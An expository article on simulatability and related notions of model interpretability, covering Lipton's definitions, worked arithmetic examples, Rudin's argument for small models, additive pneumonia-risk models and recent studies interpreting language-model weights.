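# Simulatability as a property of models: when a person can follow the whole computation

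## What it means to follow a model's prediction by hand

A machine-learning model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and the numbers it learned in training and work through every calculation behind a prediction by hand in reasonable time. Some models meet this standard, but many do not. Zachary Lipton defined the term this way in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), where he tried to pin down what researchers mean when they call a model "interpretable".

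### What is inside a model

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a model as "any mathematical construct that processes input data and returns output". The inputs, also called features, are the facts about a case, such as a house's age and number of bedrooms. The output is the prediction, which may be a number, such as a price, or one of a fixed set of answers, such as "spam" or "not spam". The parameters are the numbers that the model learned in training and uses in every prediction. Most parameters are weights, which multiply other numbers, and people in the field often say "weights" to mean all the parameters.

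Training is the search for good parameters. In supervised learning, the kind Lipton wrote about, a training algorithm goes through many examples with known answers, such as a 15-year-old house with three bedrooms and two bathrooms and a price of $345,000. It compares the model's predictions with those answers and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, and making a prediction means running one fixed sequence of calculations from input to output, called the forward pass. Lipton's definition covers only the forward pass, so nobody has to repeat the far longer training calculation by hand for a model to count as simulatable.

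The work needed to compute a prediction by hand depends on the kind of model. A decision tree is about the easiest case, since it is only a set of questions in a fixed order. The tree in Google's *Decision trees*, a page from a machine-learning course, sorts animals with two questions. The first is whether the animal has three or more legs. If it doesn't, the tree predicts "penguin". If it does, the second question is whether it has three or more eyes, and the tree predicts "spider" if so and "dog" if not. An animal with four legs and two eyes is therefore classified as a dog after two comparisons.

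A linear model multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the results, along with a constant called the bias. The prediction is b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …, with one weighted term per input. In an example from Google's glossary, an amusement park charges 2 euros for entry and half a euro per hour. The bias is 2, the weight is 0.5, and a four-hour visit costs 2 + 0.5·4 = 4 euros. More inputs make the sum longer but no harder. Inputs of 2, −1 and 3 with weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4 give −2.6 − 0.6 + 1.2 = −2.

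Neural networks chain such sums together. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. A very popular choice is ReLU, written max(0, ·), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this, the chained sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network would be a linear model. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before.

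### A network small enough for paper

Here is a complete neural network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one layer of two neurons, h1 and h2:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, 0.5·x1 + x2)
- score = −2·h1 + h2 − 2

The network's answer is "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise.

When x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the first neuron computes 1 − 2 = −1, which is negative, so h1 is 0. The second computes 0.5·1 + 2 = 2.5, which is positive, so h2 is 2.5. The score is −2·0 + 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the answer is "yes".

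This prediction used two inputs and seven parameters: 1 and −1 in the first neuron, 0.5 and 1 in the second, and −2, 1 and −2 in the score. It took nine steps: six arithmetic operations and three yes/no checks (is this number negative? is the final score positive?). The count leaves out multiplications by 1, which a person skips automatically; a program that performed them would need thirteen steps. Either way, the job takes well under a minute.

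A different input shows what the max step does. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the first neuron gives 2, and the second gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, as before. The score is now −4 + 2.5 − 2 = −3.5, so the answer is "no". The max step set the first neuron's output to 0 at (1, 2), so that neuron didn't affect the score, but at (3, 1) it contributes the −4 that makes the answer "no".

Following a prediction by hand requires the model's parameters, and for many current systems only the developer has them. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, distinguishes closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's interface, from open models, whose developers publish the weights. An outsider therefore cannot work through a closed model by hand, whatever its size. Even with the parameters, a person could follow this network perfectly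 without knowing what it is for, since the calculation at (1, 2) did not depend on what x1 and x2 measure or what question the "yes" answers.

### Why Lipton wanted a definition

Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, thought it much too hasty to contrast interpretable models with black boxes, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot reason about. Most people would probably draw that contrast between the amusement-park model and a big neural network. *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a post on the data-science website KDnuggets, contains an early version of the argument, and Lipton ran a web search for it to check how common the black-box story was. The story is still common, and Google's glossary calls most linear regression models "highly interpretable" because one merely has to look at the weights.

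In a 2016 workshop paper, Lipton observed that researchers were calling their models interpretable without defining the term. After reading the literature, he concluded that it had no agreed definition, rather than one so widely accepted that nobody had written it down. He complained that papers nevertheless used the word "in a quasimathematical way".

Lipton began by asking why people want interpretability. Models are usually judged by their accuracy on examples they did not see in training. If people cared only about that accuracy, a sufficiently accurate model would need no interpretation, so the demand for interpretation suggests that they have goals the score doesn't measure. One of Lipton's examples is a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real,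 because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk, and the model's accuracy on the old data would not have revealed this problem. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, adds more everyday cases, such as an applicant who is refused a loan and wants the reasons in order to contest them.

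These goals differ, and Lipton found that the methods also differ, falling into two families. Transparency addresses the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation addresses the question "what else can the model tell me?"

Lipton divided transparency by how much of the model it covers:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model: a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time.
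- Decomposability concerns the parts: each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure: people understand how it behaves, for instance because they can prove that it reaches a unique solution.

The small network above easily meets the simulatability standard. Whether it is decomposable depends on what x1 and x2 stand for, and its equations contain no information about how it was trained.

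A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, and it need not follow the model's actual calculations. It might be a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affect the prediction, a comparison with similar cases (for example, that a model classed a tumour as malignant because the tumour resembles certain others), or an explanation in words. Lipton describes work by Samantha Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses moves in a game and a second model explains them. Krening and colleagues trained the second model to match explanations that human players had given, so its explanations can sound right even if they don't describe how the first model chose its moves.

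People explain their decisions all the time, but nobody can step through the workings of a brain, and the process that makes a decision may well be separate from the one that explains it afterwards. On Lipton's account, human decisions can be explained post hoc but have none of the three kinds of transparency. Anyone who says that human decision-makers are interpretable and neural networks are not is therefore using "interpretable" in two different senses.

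Lipton ranks neither transparency nor post-hoc explanation above the other. Post-hoc explanation lets a developer keep an accurate but opaque model and explain it later, but a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce accounts that are plausible and false. Lipton compares this to university admissions, where journalists and social scientists have found that talk of "leadership" or "originality" disguised racial or gender discrimination. Transparency avoids this problem because the steps a person follows are the steps the model takes, but insisting on it may mean giving up predictive power. Lipton advises anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to say in which sense.

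Few papers on explaining models formally define what an explanation is meant to achieve. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 such papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method while only 11% gave a formal definition. A language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a small sample, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between them is far too wide for that to matter. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports that some authors still carefully distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" while others use the words interchangeably.

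Lipton's division between the two families has held up better. Moshkovitz and colleagues draw recognisably the same line, reserving "interpretable models" for those whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a human to follow, and treating explanations produced afterwards as post-hoc explainability. They also hold that explainability is not a property of the model alone, since an explanation has value only if it is useful to somebody. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) offers a compromise in which users choose what they require of an interpretable model, and how far a given model meets those requirements is then a formal matter. Simulatability fits this quite well, since somebody has to decide how long is "reasonable", and whether a model meets that limit can then be settled by counting.

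### One word for two things

Researchers now use "simulatable" in more than one sense, as Lipton found they did with "interpretable". Some use it as Lipton did. Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, wanted models that biologists could check, so they required that a biologist be able to carry out the computations for a single example, step by step, in reasonable time. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, apply much the same test and limit the depth of their decision trees to pass it.

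Elsewhere the word refers to a score. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulatability as "an evaluation protocol for explanations" in which a person, or a language model in their place, sees an explanation and then predicts the model's output. Hase and Bansal ran early experiments of this kind on people in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). The newer use is now so common that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as the term's original purpose, citing papers from 2020 and 2024, both later than Lipton's.

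Predicting the little network's answers is different from carrying out its computation. Someone who has never seen its equations, and is told only that the answer tends to be "yes" when x2 is large, could guess many of the answers correctly without being able to carry out a single step of the calculation. Someone who has the equations could work out the answers without that hint. Here, model-level simulatability means that a person can carry out the whole forward pass, and a simulation test is an experiment in which a person, usually given an explanation, has to predict a model's output.

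This leaves two questions open. The first is how the two are related: whether a person who can work through a model's calculations can also predict its answers without doing them all, or understand why it gives them, and whether a good result in a simulation test reveals anything about the model. The second is whether a large neural network could have model-level simulatability. A person can easily work through seven parameters and nine steps, but the networks that people most want to understand are far larger, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that for many of them, including language models, nobody yet knows how to build a version that is interpretable by design.

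## The strict view: a person can work through the whole model

Lipton presents simulatability as transparency in the strictest sense, and his definition contains two conditions. The first is that a person can "contemplate the entire model at once", which he takes to mean that an interpretable model is a simple one. The second, which he treats as a way of spelling out the first, is that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. The little network with seven parameters meets both, since its three equations fit on a sticky note and the arithmetic is quick. But a model can meet either condition without the other.

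A big decision tree meets only the condition that a person can step through the computation. Nobody can take in a thousand questions at once, but someone with a printout can start at the top, answer the few questions that apply to the case, and reach the prediction within minutes.

Short rules can still be slow to apply. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, list six rules that a program learned for winning at noughts and crosses. Under one of them, a move is good if the opponent cannot win straight away and every reply still leaves the player a winning move. Applying this rule means looking ahead. If four squares are empty after the move, the opponent has four replies and the player has three answers to each, so there are up to twelve final positions to check for each move considered. Ai and colleagues also gave a learning program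 the notion of a "pair", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. It learned a different rule for the same situation, under which a good move leaves the player with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none. The player now only has to count pairs, so the second set of rules is quicker to use, even though it has eight rules instead of six.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, ask for more than Lipton does. They require that the intended audience be able to "internally simulate and reason about its entire decision-making process" for any input. The word "internally" suggests that people must do this in their heads, whereas Lipton does not rule out using paper. Reasoning about the process also requires more than carrying it out, since someone could follow one path through the big tree without understanding what the other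 questions do. Murdoch and colleagues call this a very strong constraint, and they expect models to meet it only when there are few features and the underlying relationship is simple.

One example is a model that predicts whether a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, will have a stroke within a year. An algorithm learned it from the records of 12,586 patients. The model consists of seven if-then statements, which a reader checks from the top until one fits. The first gives patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body a risk of 58.9%. The last gives a risk of 8.7% to everyone the others don't fit.

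Long before Lipton wrote, researchers wanted learned rules that people could read. Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, pointed out that a learning program may face an unlimited number of hypotheses and needs a reason to prefer one. The usual reason is simplicity, which machine-learning researchers typically measure by the length of the description, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018).

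In 1988 Donald Michie graded learning programs by what people gain from them. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues later tested his scheme experimentally in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches its rules to people, who then do the task better than people who have studied only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the ultra-strong grade as a goal for AI systems that do research. This grade differs from Lipton's standard because a person could work through a model perfectly and be no better at the task afterwards.

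*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that Michie discussed how people's understanding of a program depends on the effort needed to represent it and the effort needed to execute it. Here Michie came closer to Lipton, who arrived at a similar pair of factors without citing him.

### Total size and work per prediction

Lipton noticed that a decision tree can be very large and still make each prediction quickly. He therefore suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation that a single prediction takes.

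In a full binary tree, every question leads to two more until the last level. With ten levels, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 questions, and a person answers ten of them to get a prediction. With twenty levels, it has 1,048,575 questions, but a person answers only twenty.

A linear model uses every weight in every prediction, so a model with 1,000 features needs 1,000 multiplications and, counting the bias, 1,000 additions. Lipton connects this with the common claim that sparse linear models are more interpretable than dense ones. Training methods such as lasso set many weights to exactly zero, and if only 20 are left, a prediction takes 40 steps. A rule list falls between a decision tree and a linear model. In a list of 500 rules, a case that fits the first rule takes one check, and a case that fits none takes at least 500.

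| Model | What there is to read | Steps for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The two-neuron network | 7 parameters | 9 |
| Linear model with 1,000 features | 1,001 parameters | 2,000 |
| Full decision tree, 10 levels | 1,023 questions | 10 |
| Full decision tree, 20 levels | 1,048,575 questions | 20 |
| List of 500 rules, one condition each | 500 rules | 1 to 500 |

The two-neuron network is by far the smallest model in the table, and only a rule list that matches early takes fewer steps. The ten-level tree takes almost as few steps, and comparing two numbers is easier than multiplying them, so a person might well finish the tree first. But they would have seen only about 1% of the tree, while working through the network involves all of it.

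This is why Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. Any of them can grow until it is less transparent than a compact neural network. Ai and colleagues describe an early example in which researchers used a tree-learning program called ID3 to classify chess endgame positions, and chess experts had difficulty understanding the resulting tree because it was so complex.

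Lipton's conclusion is right, but it doesn't help people with a large network. A single neuron that takes in all 1,000 features requires as many steps as the whole linear model. So a network can take fewer steps than a linear model only if it uses fewer features or most of its weights are zero.

### How long is "reasonable"?

Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks that because human cognition has a limited capacity, the ambiguity "might only span several orders of magnitude". That is still a wide range. At five seconds per step, a person can complete 12 steps in a minute and 5,760 in an eight-hour day. The linear model with 1,000 features, which takes nearly three hours, is therefore simulatable if the limit is a day but not if it is a minute.

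People also differ in speed, so *The Complexity of Human Computation* (2017) counts steps instead of time. That still leaves open which person is meant. Murdoch and colleagues specify the intended audience, and Muggleton and colleagues define comprehensibility only relative to a named population, as the average accuracy with which its members classify new cases after briefly studying the rules. For example, one statement in the stroke list uses the term "transient ischaemic attack", which a cardiologist will recognise at once but a patient may have to look up.

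The tools a person may use matter even more, because anyone with a computer can step through any model by running it. The definition only excludes models if it limits the tools, and Lipton doesn't say which ones he would allow. He probably means pen and paper, perhaps with a calculator.

Without paper, a person is limited by how much they can remember. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021) is based on the expectation that people working through a program in their heads can hold few of its current values and will lose some along the way. Some models require much more memory than others. A person with the weights of a linear model in view has to remember only the running total, however many features there are, and a person following a tree has to remember only their place in it. But a network layer with fifty neurons produces fifty numbers, and the next layer may need all of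 them. One early system for learning chess endgame rules, which Ai and colleagues describe, limited each definition to about seven clauses, based on the estimate that short-term memory holds seven chunks, give or take two.

Whether a person can work through a model also depends on training. *The Complexity of Human Computation* proposes measuring human effort by both the work of preparation, which includes communicating the method to the person and any memorising, and the work of processing each case. A nurse who will use a scoring chart every day can spend an afternoon preparing, but a defendant who will encounter a risk model once probably can't.

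Lipton's wording covers one prediction. Murdoch and colleagues require that a person can handle any input, but only one at a time. Understanding what a model does in general takes more work. To be sure that the ten-level tree never uses a person's sex, an auditor has to read all 1,023 questions, although each prediction depends on at most ten of them.

### Rudin's case for small models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. Rudin points out that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, and that any other explanation will be wrong about the model in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether their case is among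 the other 10%.

Her main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The model predicts arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences, because the first rule doesn't apply to her but the second does. It predicts no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, because she is not male, is too young for the second rule, and does not have more than three offences. The two women differ only in age, yet the older one gets the worse prediction. The list also predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offences. Anyone who reads the four lines can find these oddities,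 and a defence lawyer could raise them in court.

The list looks like something a person made up, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from data on Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to find the best one for these data in under a minute.

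Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on the Broward County data the two make correct and incorrect predictions at similar rates. The shorter list is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three. A judge can also see what a simple model leaves out. Neither model considers the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this about COMPAS.

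This comparison shows that a court doesn't need 130 factors to do as well as COMPAS, but not that a short list can match the best complicated model. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would itself count as interpretable if its owner published it. For the broader claim, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods were about equally accurate.

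She makes a similar case for scoring systems, which are linear models with a few small whole-number weights, so a person only has to add up points. Doctors already use hundreds of them, most of them designed by doctors. The RiskSLIM algorithm learns scoring systems from data and restricts each weight to a whole number between −10 and 10. One of its models predicts arrest within three years using five terms, each with a weight of 1 or −1, so calculating the score takes little more than counting.

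Rudin also defends some models that nobody could take in at once. A lender might refuse a loan if an applicant has at least four bad past trades, or has a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, or meets any of several hundred other combinations of conditions. Any one combination justifies a refusal, so a refused applicant needs to see only the one that applied. An approved applicant would have to rule out every combination to check the decision, but Rudin assumes that nobody asks a lender to justify an approval.

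She holds that interpretability has to mean different things in different fields, and she does not call for simulatability in all of them. For images, she favours neural networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, and nobody could run one of those by hand. Her argument supports the strict view mainly for tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of past offences.

### What small models cost in accuracy

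Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, based partly on her own experience. In a project to predict electrical failures under the streets of New York, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. She gained much more by noticing problems in the data, which was easier with interpretable models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on those data, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with an interpretable model.

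Rudin also gives a theoretical reason. A finite dataset is usually not enough to identify one best model, so many models may be nearly equal in accuracy but differ in their individual predictions. Rudin calls these the Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and the argument is weak where only a few models do well. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance when the inputs are raw pixels or sound, and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

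Lipton worried that people would give up accuracy for poor reasons. He writes that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass human abilities on complex tasks. Doctors may trust a transparent model sooner, but insisting on transparency could slow improvements in health care if a less transparent model would do more for patients. He wants people who give up predictive power to make sure they are not just deferring to an institution's bias against new methods. Murdoch and colleagues also say that practitioners often face a trade-off, and that simple models do best when the underlying relationship is simple.

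Rudin and Lipton disagree less than their tone suggests. Rudin denies that interpretable models are always less accurate, while Lipton warns about cases where they are. One of Rudin's policy proposals would help to identify those cases by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Interpretable models also differ considerably from one another. Billa et al. tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 that required predicting a number and 79 that required a yes/no answer. They tuned each method separately for each dataset and scored it on unseen data, in four rounds. They counted decision trees as simulatable, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. They limited the trees to six levels, or at most 63 questions, because deeper trees would typically have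 hundreds or thousands of nodes.

For predicting a number, the best method overall was the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a learned curve for each feature and which Billa et al. classed as decomposable, not simulatable. Of the two simulatable approaches, symbolic regression ranked in the group just behind it, and a direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between its scores and the boosting machine's. Decision trees ranked in the bottom group, alongside plain linear models. So at least one simulatable approach did nearly as well as the best method tested. For yes/no answers, like those the arrest list gives, most of the methods were too close to rank, which agrees with Rudin's experience.

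But the benchmark can't settle her dispute with Lipton, because it contains no black boxes. It doesn't measure how much accuracy the trees lost because of the six-level limit, or how a large neural network would have done. Billa et al. cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a general trade-off, but that comparison focused on additive models like the boosting machine, most of which would be tedious to work through by hand.

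The benchmark does show two drawbacks of making models small. One is computing time. An algorithm that searches for the best small tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, at nearly the same accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train. The extra training time doesn't affect the person who reads the tree. The other drawback appeared in symbolic regression, which did very well on small datasets but ranked lower on large ones. Billa et al. tripled its time limit on ten of the largest datasets, and its scores barely changed. Its formulas had stayed short even where there was enough data to support longer ones, and Billa et al. attribute the decline to the method's penalty on complexity.

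## Two looser standards: understanding the parts, or understanding the training

Few people would want to work through an explainable boosting machine by hand, but a person can look at each of its learned curves and see what it adds to the prediction. Billa et al. therefore class it as decomposable, in Lipton's sense that every part has a meaning.

A question in a decision tree might mean "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of the association between one feature and the answer. Lipton's definition doesn't limit the number of parts, but it does restrict the inputs, since a weight on a feature that nobody can interpret has no intuitive explanation. Lipton says this rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. If a lender buys data without the column names, even a linear model with only three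 weights fitted to that data isn't decomposable.

Murdoch and colleagues set a looser standard, modularity, which a model meets if people can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction-making independently of the rest. A neural network with a single readable component might be modular to some degree even if the rest is opaque, whereas Lipton requires every part to be readable. Murdoch and colleagues consider modular models harder to understand than simulatable ones. Their examples range from additive models, which are among the most readable large models, to certain neural-network designs that they think give only limited insight.

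### One curve per feature

An additive model is a sum of one curve per feature:

score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

A linear model has a single weight for each feature, so each feature's effect is a straight line. An additive model lets the effect follow a curve, so the risk from age can stay flat until 50 and then climb steeply. Lipton's decomposability matches the "intelligibility" that Yin Lou and colleagues claimed for additive models in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012). They call these models easy to interpret because the features don't interact. A given age adds the same amount whatever the patient's blood pressure, so someone who has studied the curve for age knows what age contributes to every prediction.

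The pneumonia case that Lipton borrowed shows the practical value of understanding a model's parts. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients to predict who would die, so that a hospital could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The model has 56 terms: a curve for each of 46 features, and ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which a reader can view as heat maps.

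Each term contributes points, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts the total into a probability of death. The baseline is about −2.2 points, a risk of 10%. A patient under 50 gets −0.27 for age, an 86-year-old gets +0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds a point or more. Suppose the fever adds 1 point for both patients and all their other terms are zero. The younger patient's total is −2.2 − 0.27 + 1 = −1.47, a risk of 19%, and the older patient's is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of 30%.

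The term for asthma lowers the predicted risk because of the extra care that Lipton described. The same pattern had caused trouble in a 1990s project, where researchers trained neural networks that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than their other methods. A rule-learning program trained on one of the same datasets had learned that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned this too. They could have dealt with asthma, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried more that they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. So the researchers used logistic regression, a kind of linear model, although it was less accurate.

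An expert can easily repair the additive model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma adds to the risk. Caruana and colleagues had shifted every curve to average zero over the training patients, so people can remove a term without changing the average prediction. The curves also showed two patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. The additive model was also about as accurate as the alternatives. Measured by the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, it scored about 0.86, against 0.85 for two methods that combine many decision trees and 0.84 for logistic regression.

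Nobody had to follow a single patient's prediction to find these problems. Working through the prediction for one asthmatic patient would also have revealed the negative number, but working through a hundred patients without asthma might not have. For checking a whole model, readable parts can be more useful than being able to retrace one prediction.

The curves still describe only the model. The heart-rate curve looked bizarre until Caruana and colleagues noticed that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A reader who didn't know how the hospital filled in its records could have read every point correctly and still misunderstood the curve.

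### When a weight changes sign

Lipton warns against accepting decomposability blindly, because a weight that is easy to read can depend heavily on which other features the model includes. For example, the association between vaccination and flu might be positive or negative depending on whether the features include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

For example, suppose a town has 1,000 old people, 800 of them vaccinated against flu, and 1,000 young people, 200 of them vaccinated. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the rates are 2% and 4%. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups, yet 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A linear model whose only input is vaccination gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points. Adding an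 input for old age and refitting the model changes the weight on vaccination to −6 points.

Both models are fully decomposable, and each weight correctly summarizes the data. The first weight means that vaccinated people in this town catch flu slightly more often than unvaccinated people, and the second means that they catch it less often than unvaccinated people in the same age group. Decomposability does not prevent a reader from wrongly concluding from the first weight that the vaccine causes flu.

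Additive curves have the same weakness. In the pneumonia model, old age adds at most about 0.35 points. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. In that model, age adds at most about 0.03. One reason they give is that the second model has thousands of more specific features, which account for much of the risk it would otherwise attribute to age.

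Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting weights that change when the data or the model changes slightly. New data from the same town wouldn't expose the flu problem, because with enough people the weight on vaccination alone would come out near +1.2 every time. Only changing the features would expose it, and someone would first have to think of including old age.

### How far people can read the parts of a neural network

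An additive model has obvious parts. A neural network can be divided in several ways, such as into weights, neurons or layers, but none of these parts is guaranteed to correspond to a step that a person would recognise.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe a model's weights one at a time. Weights seem the least promising parts to interpret this way, because a language model has millions or billions of them and a single weight can contribute to many unrelated behaviours. The study used four small language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Two were weight-sparse, meaning that training had forced about 98% or 99% of their weights to be exactly zero, and two were ordinary dense models.

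The researchers first ablate one weight, meaning they set it to zero, then run the model on a body of text and note where its predictions change most. They show those places to a second language model, which proposes up to 100 short rules, written as code, for when the weight matters. For one weight, the winning rule was that it matters when the current token is the Python keyword "import" or "from".

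They then check each rule in two ways. First they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, which should do almost no harm if the rule is right. Then they remove it only where the rule applies, which should do nearly as much harm as removing it everywhere. To pass, a rule must account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on both checks. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would pass both checks but be uninformative.

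Given 100 attempts, some rule will fit almost any weight by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the winners again on ten fresh samples of text. This made a big difference for the dense models:

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
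| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

In one successful case, a neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights follow rules based on the number of digits, with different weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zero weights as trivially interpretable, since they do nothing, and conclude that the great majority of the parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because in a model with 99% zeros the figure would be 99% even if nobody could explain any of the other weights. Lipton requires every part to make sense, and 85% of the working weights in the better of the two sparse models are still unexplained.

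The true share of explicable weights is probably higher than 15%. The rules could refer only to tokens and rarely went beyond two or three neighbours, so a weight that matters only inside an unfinished quotation would fail even though people could easily describe it. Pass rates also differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the rules. Stronger models did better, but the sparse models always had higher pass rates, whichever one wrote the rules. However, a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, and the test doesn't address what the weight contributes at those moments.

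*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for better parts in a model's parameters than the individual weights. The weights between two layers of a network form a grid of numbers, and the paper writes each grid as a sum of much simpler grids, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one pattern in the incoming numbers by adding one pattern to the outgoing numbers, in proportion to how strongly the first pattern is present. A training procedure searches for subcomponents that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any given input. Removing any combination of the unneeded ones should leave the output unchanged, so the procedure looks for the removals that change the output most and trains the subcomponents to reduce that change.

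They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and back. The method had room for 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. On average, the model needs about 205 of them at each position in a text. Many have recognisable functions. One responds to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to words like "there" and "it" that often come before "is". To test this more systematically, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored weak activations, the subcomponents did about as well on this test as the parts that the best competing methods find.

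The decomposed model does not match the original exactly. The loss, the usual measure of a language model's errors, was 2.71 for the original and 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents that the model supposedly needed, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original had reached after only 8% to 12% of its training. A short search for damaging removals left the model's output more or less recognisable, but a longer search wrecked it. The supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore have some effect, although Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition should have to survive every such attack.

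A single subcomponent of this model contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the grid it comes from. A label such as "responds to conjunctions" summarizes how those numbers behave on a sample of text, so it is a post-hoc explanation of a part. The automatic labelling program also made mistakes, such as missing that two subcomponents respond mainly to tokens near the beginning of a text.

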